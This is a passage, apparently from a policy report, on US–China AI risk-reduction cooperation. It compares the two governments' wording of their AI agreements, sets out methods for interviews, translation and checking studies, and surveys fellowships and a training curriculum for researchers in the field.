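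The differences Siddiqui and colleagues found would show up here as well. A content test counts how often a model produces forbidden text. An uplift study gives the same tasks to two groups of beginners, one with the model and one with only the internet, and measures how much better the first group does. A model could fail the content test by reciting facts from any chemistry textbook, yet give no uplift. Another could pass because it writes nothing forbidden, but still give substantial uplift by correcting a beginner's laboratory technique. The form therefore has to state which kind of test it reports.

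Now compare this form with a joint test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons:

| Question | Common reporting format | Joint biological-weapons test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it advance dangerous capabilities? | No; it records methods that testers already use | Somewhat; a good test shows developers what to improve |
| Does it help the rival more? | Hardly, if it covers only released models | Possibly; the partner learns how to get more out of a model |
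| Does it expose secrets? | The blank form doesn't; a completed one could, for an unreleased model | Yes; the questions show which steps experts think are hardest |
| Does it give a chance to do harm? | A partner can lie on the form | Yes; the partner may get a model with its safeguards off |

The format passes easily, but the joint test fails, mainly on the third question. To find out whether a model helps, testers must ask about the steps where amateurs usually get stuck, and a list of those steps is itself useful to a weapons programme. The US and China have also publicly questioned each other's compliance with the ban on biological weapons, so each might suspect the other of using the test to learn something for its own laboratories.

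Research security rules also favor the format over the joint test. The format only requires coordination, since officials can agree on it and then fill it in separately. The joint test would require collaboration, and the National Science Foundation's ban would rule out the obvious Chinese partners for many American universities.

Biology can stay on the agenda. Each government could test its own companies' models with its own secret questions and report only that it had tested them, whether a model crossed an agreed danger line, and what the developer did about it. The other government would have to take these reports largely on trust. Verifiable audits, which let an outsider confirm that a reported result is accurate, could help later. Bucknall and colleagues point to early experiments in which testers evaluated a model without revealing their test data. Bengio and colleagues recommend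 worldwide screening of commercial orders for synthetic DNA, and the two countries could compare screening practices without discussing any AI model.

Parallel testing looks like the best next step after the format. The most capable openly downloadable models are Chinese, and anyone can test them without permission. An American and a Chinese team could each run the same reliability test on one of them and compare scores. If the scores differed, working out why would teach the teams more about each other's methods than exchanging slides would. Parallel testing would also provide the kind of contact between scientists that Ding thinks has to come first, with very little at stake if it goes badly.

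### The argument that any help is too much

Some people would object even to sharing safety research. In their view, no research is purely about safety, because customers are more likely to buy a safer model and militaries are more likely to rely on it. They would add that help with safety frees a rival's engineers for other work, and that meetings give spies an excuse to travel. Lim and Kok report that accusations of AI theft already overshadow the talks.

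Sharing safety research can help a rival, but it is still worthwhile if it reduces the danger to oneself by more. Suppose a technique for stopping runaway agents would cut the yearly chance of a serious accident at a Chinese laboratory from 2% to 1%, and that such an accident would cost the United States $100 billion. Sharing the technique is then worth $1 billion a year to Americans, regardless of any benefit to China. It is a bad bargain only if the advantage it gives Chinese developers costs the United States more than that. These figures are invented, but American officials made a similar judgment about permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They preferred the Soviet arsenal to be under firmer control, even though that improved it in some ways.

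Secrecy may also achieve very little. Much safety research is published, so Chinese engineers can often read it within months whatever officials decide. In that case, sharing it early gives them access only a few months sooner, which limits both the benefit and the harm.

The case for sharing is weaker for some techniques than for others. Nobody can measure very well how much a shared technique would help the rival, and a person who expects a war over Taiwan will estimate that it helps a lot. A method that makes all of a model's answers more reliable would improve a targeting system as much as a hospital's software. A method that only stops a system or protects it from theft adds much less to what the system can do. Even these methods can have side effects, since leaders who trust them may deploy their weapons more widely.

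The objection is most convincing against shared computer clusters and joint tests of unreleased models, which give the partner access to something valuable. The screen also rates these as risky. The objection is much weaker against a reporting form or a test of a model anyone can download, because a spy could take almost nothing from either.

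## Reading American and Chinese evidence

Most of what outsiders know about US–China AI talks comes from short official texts, press conferences and people who attended meetings. A researcher who takes these sources at face value will sometimes report an agreement where one side only expressed a hope. Officials in Washington and Beijing also write for different readers, so a sentence that would bind an agency in one capital may be publicity in the other.

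### Who is speaking, and with what authority

| Source | Who speaks, and to whom | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **China:** laws and regulations | The legislature, the State Council (the cabinet) or a ministry, to companies and local officials | Binding, and ranked in that order |
| Leaders' speeches | Xi or another senior leader, first of all to the Party | Sets the direction for every ministry, usually without details |
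| Ministry statements | A spokesperson, mostly to reporters | Official position on that day |
| State media | Editors under Party supervision, to readers at home or abroad | High for official texts they reprint, low for their own commentary |
| Expert commentary | Professors and think-tank staff, to officials and the public | None, though some of them advise ministries |
| Company policies | Company staff, to regulators and customers | The company can change them |
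| **United States:** statutes | Congress and the president, to everyone under US law | Binding until Congress repeals them or a court strikes them down |
| Executive orders | The president, to federal agencies | Binding on agencies, but the next president can revoke them |
| Fact sheets | White House staff, to the press and voters | No legal force |
| Officials' remarks | One official, to whoever is listening | Depends on whether the official runs the policy |
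| Congressional documents | Members, committees or advisory commissions, mostly to other politicians | None, unless a bill becomes law |

A document's apparent rank can lead readers to underestimate or overestimate its authority. In 2024, China's standards committee TC260 issued requirements for generative AI services that were not a law, but companies had to assess their models against them before a public launch. By contrast, the draft AI laws published by Chinese legal scholars have no official standing. Chinese analysts can make the same kind of mistake about Washington, for example by treating a congressional commission's call for an AI "Manhattan Project" as American policy.

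State media are most useful when they reprint an official text, but even then the wording may be inexact. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, whether a document that the United States had signed with nine other countries would affect the Shenzhen summit. The document is a declaration on AI in the version that the financial outlet Yicai (2026) took from state television, but an agreement on AI supply chains in China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). Mao's answer also varies slightly, with AI serving "all humanity" in the first version and humanity's "common well-being" in the second. A declaration usually creates no duties, but an agreement may, so anyone who needs the exact words should check the ministry's own transcript.

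Commentary in state media mainly shows what officials are happy for people to read. After the September summit, China's state radio (2026) quoted scholars from Renmin University, Fudan University and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. All praised the results, and none raised a problem with the agreement. Their comments are better treated as one piece of evidence about the official line than as three independent opinions. A commentary by China Economic Net (2026) went beyond that line by calling the AI dialogue a new "regular" platform, although the official list included only one more meeting. Stan also called it regular, so the error isn't limited to Chinese writers.

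A Chinese publication can also carry a foreigner's opinion. Caixin's November commentary on the talks is by Gilad Abiri, a foreign legal scholar. He wants the two governments to next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, but his proposal is not evidence of what Beijing wants.

A refusal to answer can be informative. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao when the AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026). Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Ministry had named Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent as the leaders of the first AI talks, the same site reported. The Foreign Ministry probably doesn't run the dialogue, so its refusal to answer matters less than one from the Commerce Ministry would.

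American officials speak more freely than Chinese officials and disagree in public more often. In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent had to play down differences over chip restrictions between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, AsiaOne reported. A remark by one cabinet member is weak evidence of American policy if another department writes the rules.

### The September agreement, line by line

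The White House posted its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight in Washington on 25 September. Xinhua issued a news flash about six hours later and its full English list about four hours after that. The table compares the lines on AI. The American wording is as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, and the last column is a literal translation of the Chinese list in China Central Television's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

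| Point | White House | Chinese government, in English | Chinese government, in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | "The two countries established" | "The two sides agree on the establishment of" | Both sides agree to establish |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | China–US AI dialogue |
| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" | Exchange on AI-related risks and benefits |
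| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | The next dialogue will take place in November this year |
| Channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "agree" and "AI" | Both sides agree to establish a communication channel for AI incidents |

The most visible difference is the name. The White House announced an agreement on the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list doesn't mention it. In Xinhua's Chinese report on the Shenzhen meeting two months later, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Trump proposes more cooperation on 超级智能 (super intelligence), while Xi speaks of 人工智能 (artificial intelligence). Xinhua's shorter English report leaves out Trump's proposal. Xi may have raised no objection to the term in private, but his government treats it as Trump's word.

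The American term can also mislead Chinese readers, because 超级智能 is the normal Chinese term for AI far beyond human ability. A reader who missed the renaming could think that Trump wanted to build such a system with China. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) put the term in quotation marks, so readers can at least see that something is odd about it.

The difference between "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one could decide whether someone had broken the promise. A meeting on 25 October would have satisfied only the American text. A meeting on 20 November would have satisfied the Chinese text, but not the strictest reading of the American one, in which "by November" means before the month begins. The most likely explanation is careless drafting, since both governments were already planning for Shenzhen. But a researcher who reports that the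 two sides "agreed to meet in November" has chosen the Chinese version without saying so.

The American text describes a dialogue that already exists, while the Chinese text describes one that the two governments have yet to create. "Next" makes sense in both because the Commerce Ministry counted that week's New York talks as the first AI dialogue. The Chinese line on the channel omits the word "bilateral". The omission might be deliberate, since Beijing reportedly wanted to include more countries in the discussion, but one missing adjective is very weak evidence.

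Xinhua's successive English versions hint at how the text came about. The flash, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), and a longer summary, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), both announced a "next round" and a channel for "AI-related incidents". These phrases look like translations from Chinese. The final list used "next exchange" and otherwise matched the White House version almost word for word. The negotiators had probably agreed on an English text, though Xinhua's editors may instead have copied the American one. If there was an agreed text, at least one government changed the name, the verb or the date afterwards.

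Other items in the two lists differ in similar ways. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) cites a White House statement that the leaders agreed Iran can never have a nuclear weapon. The wording in the Chinese list is that Iran should honour its own commitment not to develop one. Yonhap also reported that the summit covered North Korea, which the Chinese list doesn't mention. Each government seems to have published the parts of the conversation that suited it, in words it could defend at home, so the gaps in the AI passage don't necessarily indicate a dispute specific to AI.

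### Bessent's account of Shenzhen and the Chinese silence

No joint text supports Bessent's statement that the presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The closest Chinese sentence is Xi's call, in Xinhua's report, to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention weapons or armed forces, and it gives only Xi's view of what the two countries should do. Xinhua reported the points of agreement separately. They were that the meeting was constructive and that the two sides would draw up an action plan.

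Trump's own account is different again. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), he told reporters at the White House on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to make safety rules for AI together. The short report has nothing about the military. Sputnik published the remark in Chinese, with "rules" in the quotation and "measures" in the headline, so the White House recording would be a better source for his exact words.

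The mismatch has at least three possible explanations. Xi may have agreed explicitly and Beijing left it out, perhaps because the Chinese military had not approved any wording. Xi may have made his general remark about human control and Bessent applied it to the military. Or Trump may have proposed the rule and mistaken Xi's politeness for consent.

The Lima statement of 2024 is the best available precedent. Both governments published the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, so Beijing has been willing to publish a commitment on military AI that it had accepted. Suppose a researcher starts out 60% confident that Xi explicitly agreed, and thinks Beijing would publish a real agreement of this kind 70% of the time. Beijing's silence then lowers that confidence to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40), or about 31%. The inputs are guesses and a single precedent is limited evidence, but the silence should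 still lower the researcher's confidence somewhat.

It isn't a denial, however. No Chinese official appears to have contradicted Bessent, and doing so would have embarrassed both presidents a month before their next meeting. A careful study could report that Bessent described such an agreement and that Xi publicly called for AI to stay under human control. It should not list the military pledge as a Chinese commitment until matching words appear in the action plan or come from China's Defence Ministry.

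### Expert dialogues and interviews

Track 2 meetings and interviews can reveal what official texts leave out, such as which agency is blocking a proposal. They are also the hardest evidence for others to check.

The first problem is how participants are selected. Organisers tend to invite people they already know, who speak English and think talking is worthwhile. Chinese participants often need their employer's approval to attend. Agreement among such people is weak evidence of wider support. The same few dozen experts also attend many of the meetings, so reports from ten dialogues may contain far fewer than ten independent findings.

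Participants also have official lines to follow. Chinese experts commonly begin with their government's published position, and Americans who hope for a government job have reason to be careful too. A researcher learns most when someone departs from the line, for example when they stop repeating a demand they made at every earlier meeting.

What experts are permitted to say changes over time. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan, speaking at a public Brookings event in October 2026, as saying that an official dialogue matters because it shows a "green light from the top in China". If he is right, Chinese experts may have spoken more openly after September because they had more permission to do so. A researcher comparing interviews from 2025 and 2026 could then mistake that openness for a change in opinion.

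The China Daily article also shows why public events are easier to use than private ones. China Daily is state media, but the article included a blunt "no" from James Andrew Lewis, a former negotiator with China, who was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI. The article is less clear about who hoped for what from the November talks. It attributes two desired outcomes, a structured continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about incidents, to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, then describes Chan endorsing "the two things" as if they were his own. Anyone who wants to quote either man can look for a recording, but after a closed meeting there would be no way to settle who said what.

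Closed meetings often follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. The rule makes people more candid, but it also means that two papers may quote the same speaker without readers knowing. Researchers can partly make up for this by reporting how many people they interviewed in each country, when, and in what language. They can also report how many interviewees held a particular view, since "four of eleven Chinese interviewees" is much more useful than "Chinese experts believe".

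Anonymity also means different things in the two systems. Yuyuan Tantian is linked to state television, so the unnamed person who gave it the expected agenda for November was probably speaking with permission. An unnamed American official may be trying to block the policy they are describing.

In such a small field, a job description can identify someone. Suppose 40 people attend a dialogue, including six Chinese engineers, one of whom used to work in a ministry. Everyone who attended will know who "a Chinese engineer with government experience" is. A sensible rule is to use only descriptions that fit at least five attendees.

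The consequences for that engineer could be serious. China's revised counter-espionage law of 2023 covers documents and data relating to national security and interests without clearly defining either, so an interviewee can't be sure which subjects are safe. The risk can also grow after the interview if US–China relations get worse. Researchers should agree on terms with the interviewee beforehand, store names apart from notes, avoid carrying either across a border, and let people withdraw a quotation later. If they are still unsure whether a quotation is safe to use, they should leave it out, because a study shouldn't depend on one anonymous quotation.

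### Translation and selective quotation

The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) means both safety, as in preventing accidents, and security, as in stopping attackers. In Shenzhen, Xi spoke of 安全风险. Xinhua's English report has "safety risks", while its Russian report (2026) has only "risks linked to AI". A translator could equally well have written "security risks". A count of how often Chinese leaders mention AI safety would therefore depend on the translation used. The rest of Xi's sentence is about human control, which makes "safety" a reasonable choice here, but a study should give the Chinese word when an argument depends on it. The word for "incident", 事件, can also mean any event, so negotiators can't rely on it to set a threshold for alerts.

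The best-known distortion of Chinese AI policy is Eric Schmidt's paraphrase of the AI development plan that the State Council published in July 2017. The plan set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. That November Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a Washington conference that the Chinese would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. He added that the Chinese government had said so.

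The plan's goals were ambitious but different. By 2020 China was to keep pace with the world's advanced level, and by 2025 some of its technologies and applications were to be world-leading. By 2030 its AI as a whole was to be world-leading, and China was to become a 主要 centre of AI innovation. 主要 can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so translators can defend both "the world's main centre" and "a major world centre". Neither means domination, because a country can lead alongside others, whereas a plan to dominate would suggest that Beijing did not want to share the field. Schmidt's version therefore supported an AI race much better than the plan itself did.

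Chinese reports of American statements can contain errors too. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* says that Bessent, speaking in New York on 10 November, described the incident channel as already agreed. Phoenix TV reported that Washington hoped to build one with China, which turned a commitment into a wish. It also made a trivial error about the date, placing the event on 11 November in New York, although it was only about four in the morning there when its report appeared.

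### Checks to apply to a study

A reader can test a study of US–China AI risk reduction without knowing Chinese, though some of these checks go faster with a colleague who does:

1. Look up who issued each important document and whether it is a draft, in force or revoked. "China plans" should not rest on a professor's blog post, nor "the United States plans" on a bill that has passed one chamber.
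2. See whether the authors read the originals. Chinese titles in the references are a good sign. The comparison of 44 documents by Siddiqui and colleagues passes this check.
3. For every claim that the two governments "agreed", find the text from each side. A news headline that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI fails this check.
4. Trace news reports back to their origin. The Commerce Ministry's September statement reached readers through state television, Wallstreetcn and Global Times, but it is still one statement.
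5. Compare like with like. A study that sets Chinese law against American company policy will find differences that have nothing to do with the two countries.
6. Read the sentences before and after a striking quotation, and ask a second translator about any word that the argument depends on.
7. For interviews, look for the number of people, how the authors chose them and who refused. If the study gives none of this, treat its interviews as background.
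8. Check when the authors stopped collecting evidence. A study that ended in August 2026 has neither the incident channel nor the November chip rule.
9. Ask what evidence would have changed the authors' conclusion and whether they looked for it. On Shenzhen, that means searching for a Chinese account before writing that China made a promise.

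## What fellowships and academic programmes provide

No programme seems to teach the full mix of Chinese, computing and policy that this research needs. The closest is a PhD fellowship from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which has five fellows and took no applications in autumn 2026. Most alternatives last about three months.

### The FLI fellowship

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that funds research on severe risks from AI and campaigns for stricter regulation. Its first fellowships supported PhD students and postdoctoral researchers who study how AI could cause an existential catastrophe (Gilgallon, 2021, *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*). FLI named them after Vitalik Buterin, a major donor and co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The US–China fellowship followed three years later. *People group*, a listing on FLI's website, dates the programme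 to 9 September 2024, and the first three fellows form the class of 2025. The University of Vienna still advertises it under a longer name, the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in US-China AI governance collaboration.

The terms are in Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*. Applicants must either plan to do PhD research on US–China AI governance or already be PhD students who would otherwise have no funding for it. Fellows receive:

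- tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension
- $40,000 a year to live on, at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada
- $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing
- invitations to events with other researchers in the field

FLI also refunds shortlisted applicants' fees for applying to up to five PhD programmes, which helps people applying for a PhD and the fellowship in the same autumn.

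The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has advertised its technical fellowships as open to all nationalities, and it lists no citizenship condition for its US–China fellowship. According to FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, technical PhD fellows who join a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic within two years of finishing must give half their pay to charity. FLI lists no such condition for US–China fellows.

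FLI has two research priorities for the US–China programme. The first is whether global governance can ease a race in which countries cut corners on safety. A student might study the political conditions under which rivals cooperate, or the features of AI that make agreements easier or harder. FLI points applicants to Ding's work on nuclear safety and to Vaynman and Volpe's on dual-use technology. The second priority is the current state of US–China collaboration on AI governance and where more contact would help. Possible topics include how the two countries differ in their approaches to AI risk, whether norms, standards, treaties or new institutions would suit them best, and what third countries could do.

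A political scientist could start on almost any of these topics, but an engineer would find less to work with because FLI's examples don't cover building verification tools or rehearsing an incident channel. They also don't cover measuring the effects of export controls. A good proposal on any of these three topics might still qualify.

FLI has published short profiles of the 2025 class (Kayla Blomquist, John Ferguson and Ruofei Wang) but apparently none of the 2026 class. The table adds information from other public pages.

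| Fellow | University and class | Subject | Earlier experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kayla Blomquist | Oxford, 2025 | Social, political and bureaucratic causes of US–China AI competition, and ways to reduce it | US diplomat in China for four years |
| John Ferguson | Cambridge, 2025 | AI policy within and between the two countries | Worked for Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt; master's degree at Tsinghua |
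| Ruofei Wang | Southern Denmark, 2025 | US–China governance of military AI | Policy work for British, American and European institutions |
| Kristy Loke | King's College London, 2026 | No thesis topic found | Research on China's AI strategy and governance |
| Oskar Galeev | Johns Hopkins, 2026 | No thesis topic found | No FLI profile |

The Oxford Internet Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship* has the fullest description of a thesis. It doesn't name the student, but the topic matches that of Blomquist, who studies at the institute. The thesis compares how the United States, China and other states use AI to gain status and to make their conduct look legitimate. It draws on constructivism, a theory of international relations in which ideas and identities shape what states want. This could help with the design of testing schemes, for example, because if Beijing cares about its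 rank, it may reject a scheme that treats Chinese laboratories as pupils, even if the technical terms suit it.

Kristy Loke moved from short programmes to a PhD, according to her website. She worked in corporate finance in Hong Kong, then held positions at GovAI, Concordia AI and MATS, a research training programme. According to her *Research publications*, she co-authored the verification report led by Harack and the comparison of 44 Chinese and American documents. At least four of the five fellows had worked in policy or research before their fellowships, so the money has mainly helped people with relevant experience specialise further.

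In autumn 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) stopped taking applications for all its fellowships. The only reason it gives in *Fellowships* is that it wants to "reflect on the program and reassess its direction", and it gives no date for reopening. The last deadline for the US–China fellowship was 21 November 2025. If the usual timetable holds, no fellows will start in 2027, and a student who starts in 2028 would finish in the early 2030s. FLI has given no sign that the pause affects current fellows.

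### What a PhD fellow costs

The stipend totals $200,000 over five years (5 × $40,000). The research fund brings this to $210,000 if FLI pays it only once. Tuition depends on the university, the student's nationality and the length of the degree, and FLI doesn't publish how much it pays.

The total in the table is an estimate based on rounded fees, close to what universities charged around 2025, and an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound. It assumes that British universities charge full fees for three years and that the student needs a fourth year to finish.

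| Example | Stipend | Tuition | Research fund | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British student at a UK university, about £5,000 a year | $160,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $190,000 |
| Overseas student at Oxford, about £30,000 a year | $160,000 | $120,000 | $10,000 | $290,000 |
| Student at Johns Hopkins, about $65,000 a year for five years | $200,000 | $325,000 | $10,000 | $535,000 |

The Johns Hopkins figure is an upper limit. American universities often reduce or waive tuition for PhD students, and a full waiver would bring the cost down to $210,000. A fellow who joins partway through a degree also costs less. The Oxford project runs for two and a half years, from October 2025 to April 2028, which comes to about $100,000 in stipend.

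On these assumptions, the five fellows would cost FLI between $1 million and $1.7 million in total, excluding staff time. Wang's cost is the least certain because FLI gives no stipend for Denmark, where PhD students usually earn a salary and pay no tuition.

One other PhD fellowship, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, could fill a small part of the gap left by the pause. It funds students who work on cooperation problems involving several AI systems. According to *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*, the 2026 round paid up to $40,000 a year for up to three years, did not cover tuition, and was open to all nationalities. A thesis on how two navies' autonomous systems might escalate a confrontation could plausibly qualify, but one on Chinese export licensing would not.

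### Shorter programmes

Of the short programmes, MATS, a nonprofit that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, comes closest to the subject. One of MATS's streams is run by the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. According to MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, fellows can work on aligning Chinese and Western safety tests, on incident reports and crisis procedures, or on verification tools that could support an international commitment. These topics are much closer to the negotiators' current problems than FLI's examples. The mentor, Yawen Duan, once held FLI's technical fellowship at Cambridge. Fellows meet one-on-one with him for one or two hours a week and spend the first two weeks choosing a project, which leaves about ten weeks for research.

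GovAI runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington. In London, fellows can choose their own project (*UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*) or take one that an outside organisation has proposed. In summer 2026, those organisations included the British government's AI Security Institute (*UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*). The Washington fellowship has a part-time version for people who already work in think tanks or government offices there (*DC Winter Fellowship 2027*).

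Some university programmes specialise in China and technology. Blomquist and Scott Singer co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose fellowship trains people in US–China relations and AI. The fellowship is open only to Oxford graduate students and affiliated researchers, according to the listing *Fellowship, Oxford China Policy Lab*. The lab recruited for 2026, but it is unclear whether there will be a 2027 cohort.

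The University of Pennsylvania's project on US–China relations also invited applications for its fourth cohort in 2026 (Opportunities for Youth, 2026). The project covers six areas, from trade to human rights, and AI could fall under science and technology or national security. The university's earlier *Call for Fellowship Applications* (2023) asked applicants to outline a paper with recommendations for US policy towards China. The fellowship suits people who already know the subject and need readers in Washington.

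The Technology and Geopolitics Fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center comes later in an academic career. PhD students must have passed their general examinations, and the centre expects fellows to finish a dissertation or another substantial publication. The fellowship provides a desk, colleagues and a stipend, but no basic training.

Fellowships offer some mid-career places, but few concern China. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, runs an AI policy fellowship. Its *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists senior fellows who came from other careers, and its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists one who had represented the United States in weapons negotiations at the UN. People like her could teach younger researchers how a delegation agrees on a text.

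Britain has two general schemes that could support this work. Oxford Policy Engagement Network's *Visiting Fellowships For Policy Professionals* (2026) offered UK policy staff places in ten departments and units between January and July 2026. Oxford Faculty of Law's *UKRI policy fellowships 2026 (Sector Transition)* describes a scheme that places researchers with policy organisations. Applications for the next round, which starts in May 2027, closed in September. A core policy fellowship can cost up to £180,000, of which the national research funder pays 80% and the university pays the rest, up to £36,000.

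### Programmes in China

Tsinghua University's Schwarzman College and Peking University's Yenching Academy offer funded master's degrees taught in English. Neither focuses on AI risk, but graduates can specialise in it later. Sihao Huang, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed for its podcast, studied industrial policy and US–China relations at Schwarzman in 2022–23. He later worked on semiconductor policy at RAND, an American research organisation, and started a PhD at Oxford. Ferguson also attended Schwarzman.

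Tsinghua's research centres are closer to Chinese policy than the master's programmes, though a foreigner would probably have to join as a visitor or employee. 80,000 Hours reports that the dean of the university's Institute for AI International Governance chairs an expert committee set up by the Ministry of Science and Technology. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, heads its Center for International Security and Strategy, and the science minister chairs the board of a third centre. Chinese citizenship helps most in institutes that work this closely with government. Foreigners may now find it easier to join technical laboratories, because China introduced a K visa for foreign scientists and engineers in October 2025.

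### Pay, language and access compared

| Programme and latest intake | Length and pay | Chinese lessons | Technical training | Access to officials | Chinese nationals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLI PhD; paused | Up to 5 years; $40,000 a year and tuition | Depends on university | Depends on university | Depends on the student | No bar listed |
| MATS, Safe AI Forum stream; January 2027 | 12 weeks; $19,200 and housing | None listed | Mentoring, but fellows need technical literacy first | Mostly indirect | Can apply; J-1 visa costs covered |
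| GovAI, Washington; January 2027 | 3 months; $21,000 | None listed | Not the main purpose | Good | Only with the right to work in the US |
| GovAI, London; January 2027 | 12 weeks; stipend | None listed | Seminars on the whole field | Some, through partner projects | No bar listed |
| Oxford China Policy Lab; 2026 | 3 months part-time; no pay listed | None listed | Some AI policy | Through its network | If already at Oxford |
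| UK policy fellowships; May 2027 | 18 months; up to £180,000 in project costs | None | None | Up to a year with a policy organisation | Depends on post and vetting |
| Schwarzman College; yearly | 1 year; tuition and living costs | Yes | Little | Guest speakers and visits | Yes |

Short fellowships pay about twice as much per month as FLI's PhD stipend. FLI pays about $3,300 a month, compared with $7,000 at GovAI in Washington and $6,400 at MATS. MATS also budgets $24,000 per fellow for computing, though someone writing about crisis hotlines would need little of it. One five-year PhD stipend would fund about ten MATS stipends. The better choice depends on the work needed, because ten fellows could each draft an incident form in a winter, but none would have time to learn Chinese or build trusted contacts in Beijing.

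Chinese lessons are the biggest omission in the AI fellowships. The US State Department allots about 2,200 class hours for an English speaker to reach a professional level in Mandarin. Even a 12-week fellowship with 25 hours of lessons a week and no research would provide only 300. The Safe AI Forum stream addresses this through recruitment, by including native or bilingual Chinese among the things it looks for.

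People who need to learn Chinese have to find a separate programme first. CSAA's *2027 CIW China Studies Fellowship* offers Australian graduates a year in Suzhou from February 2027, with two semesters of intensive Chinese, four courses on China and a summer internship or research project. Singer learned Chinese partly through a fellowship from the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, according to DigiChina's *Scott Singer*. Young Americans have fewer options now that the US government has suspended several of its programmes in mainland China.

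Chinese nationals face different obstacles in the US and Britain. GovAI doesn't sponsor visas for its Washington fellowship, which rules out most applicants living in China. MATS pays for the visa, but a US consulate can still refuse it, so the programme's London places may be a safer choice. Britain's security vetting generally doesn't cover politics degrees, so a Chinese student could find it easier to study AI treaties there than the engineering needed to verify them.

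### A curriculum built around the tasks

The curriculum below starts from the work that researchers would have to produce. Each exercise ends with something that a teacher can check.

| Task | What students learn | Exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Programming, how computer clusters train models, probability, basic cryptography | Design an inspection plan for a declared training run while another student plans how to cheat |
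| Incident channels | Crisis history, how government duty offices work, how to read computer logs | Run a 12-hour crisis with two teams in separate rooms and incomplete facts |
| Export controls | Licensing law, trade economics, compute arithmetic | Decide which of ten invented data centres need a licence under the November chip rule, then estimate the delay it causes |
| Sharing safety research | Model testing, statistics, handling of sensitive information | Have two teams test the same public model and explain any difference in scores |
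| All of these | Chinese, interview methods, research security rules | Translate a new official text, then defend each doubtful word to a second reader |

For verification, most students need probability more than advanced machine learning. Suppose the cheating student falsifies 50 of the 10,000 stretches in a training run. An inspector who reruns 300 at random has about a 78% chance of finding at least one false stretch, and needs to rerun about 600 for a 95% chance. If the student falsifies half as many, the inspector has to rerun roughly twice as many for the same chance. Students who have done this calculation will ask how small a violation matters before they promise that an agreement can be verified. Those who go on to design monitoring equipment also need a full engineering education.

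Studying past crises should teach students to distinguish equipment failures from failures of authority and political choice. Students could read the record of the 2001 collision near Hainan one hour at a time, without knowing what came next, and write down at each point whom they would call. The two-room exercise then adds time pressure. Including former officials would make it more realistic, especially if one of them refused to take calls during the exercise.

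Lawyers and economists answer different questions about export controls. A lawyer can work out from the definitions that two linked data centres count as one. An economist asks how the customer will respond, for example by renting elsewhere, buying Chinese chips or writing more efficient software. A student trained only in law will tend to assume that a rule works as written, while an economics student with no legal training may misread the rule and analyse the wrong one.

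Chinese language classes should run through every year, with texts that match the other courses. In the verification term, students could read Chinese technical standards. In the crisis term, they could read Foreign Ministry transcripts and practise writing short messages under time pressure. Students from China could spend the same hours on English legal drafting and on how American agencies and courts work.

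By a rough estimate, learning Chinese would take up most of a student's training time. If computing and statistics take 300 hours, crisis history 150, and law and economics another 150, those subjects need 600 hours. Chinese adds 2,200, almost four-fifths of the 2,800-hour total. Over a five-year PhD, that total comes to nearly 12 hours a week for 48 weeks a year, on top of the thesis. The 600 hours are a guess, and a student who only needs to read official texts can manage with less Chinese. But someone who already knows Chinese could cover the other subjects in about 15 full-time weeks. A programme with little money would probably do best to recruit people who already read Chinese and teach them the rest.

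### What one person needs and what a team can supply

A few people combine most of these skills. Emmie Hine, profiled by ChinaFile, studied computer science and Chinese as an undergraduate. Her master's thesis compared American and Chinese AI policy, and she then took a PhD in law, science and technology. She needed three degrees to learn these skills, so a field that relied on people like her would stay very small.

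Every researcher needs enough probability theory to question a detection rate and enough technical knowledge to understand what a compute threshold measures. They also need to know which office in each government can make a decision, and when a detail is too sensitive to publish or send to a colleague. Basic Chinese helps because it lets a researcher find the original word behind a disputed translation, even if someone else has to interpret it.

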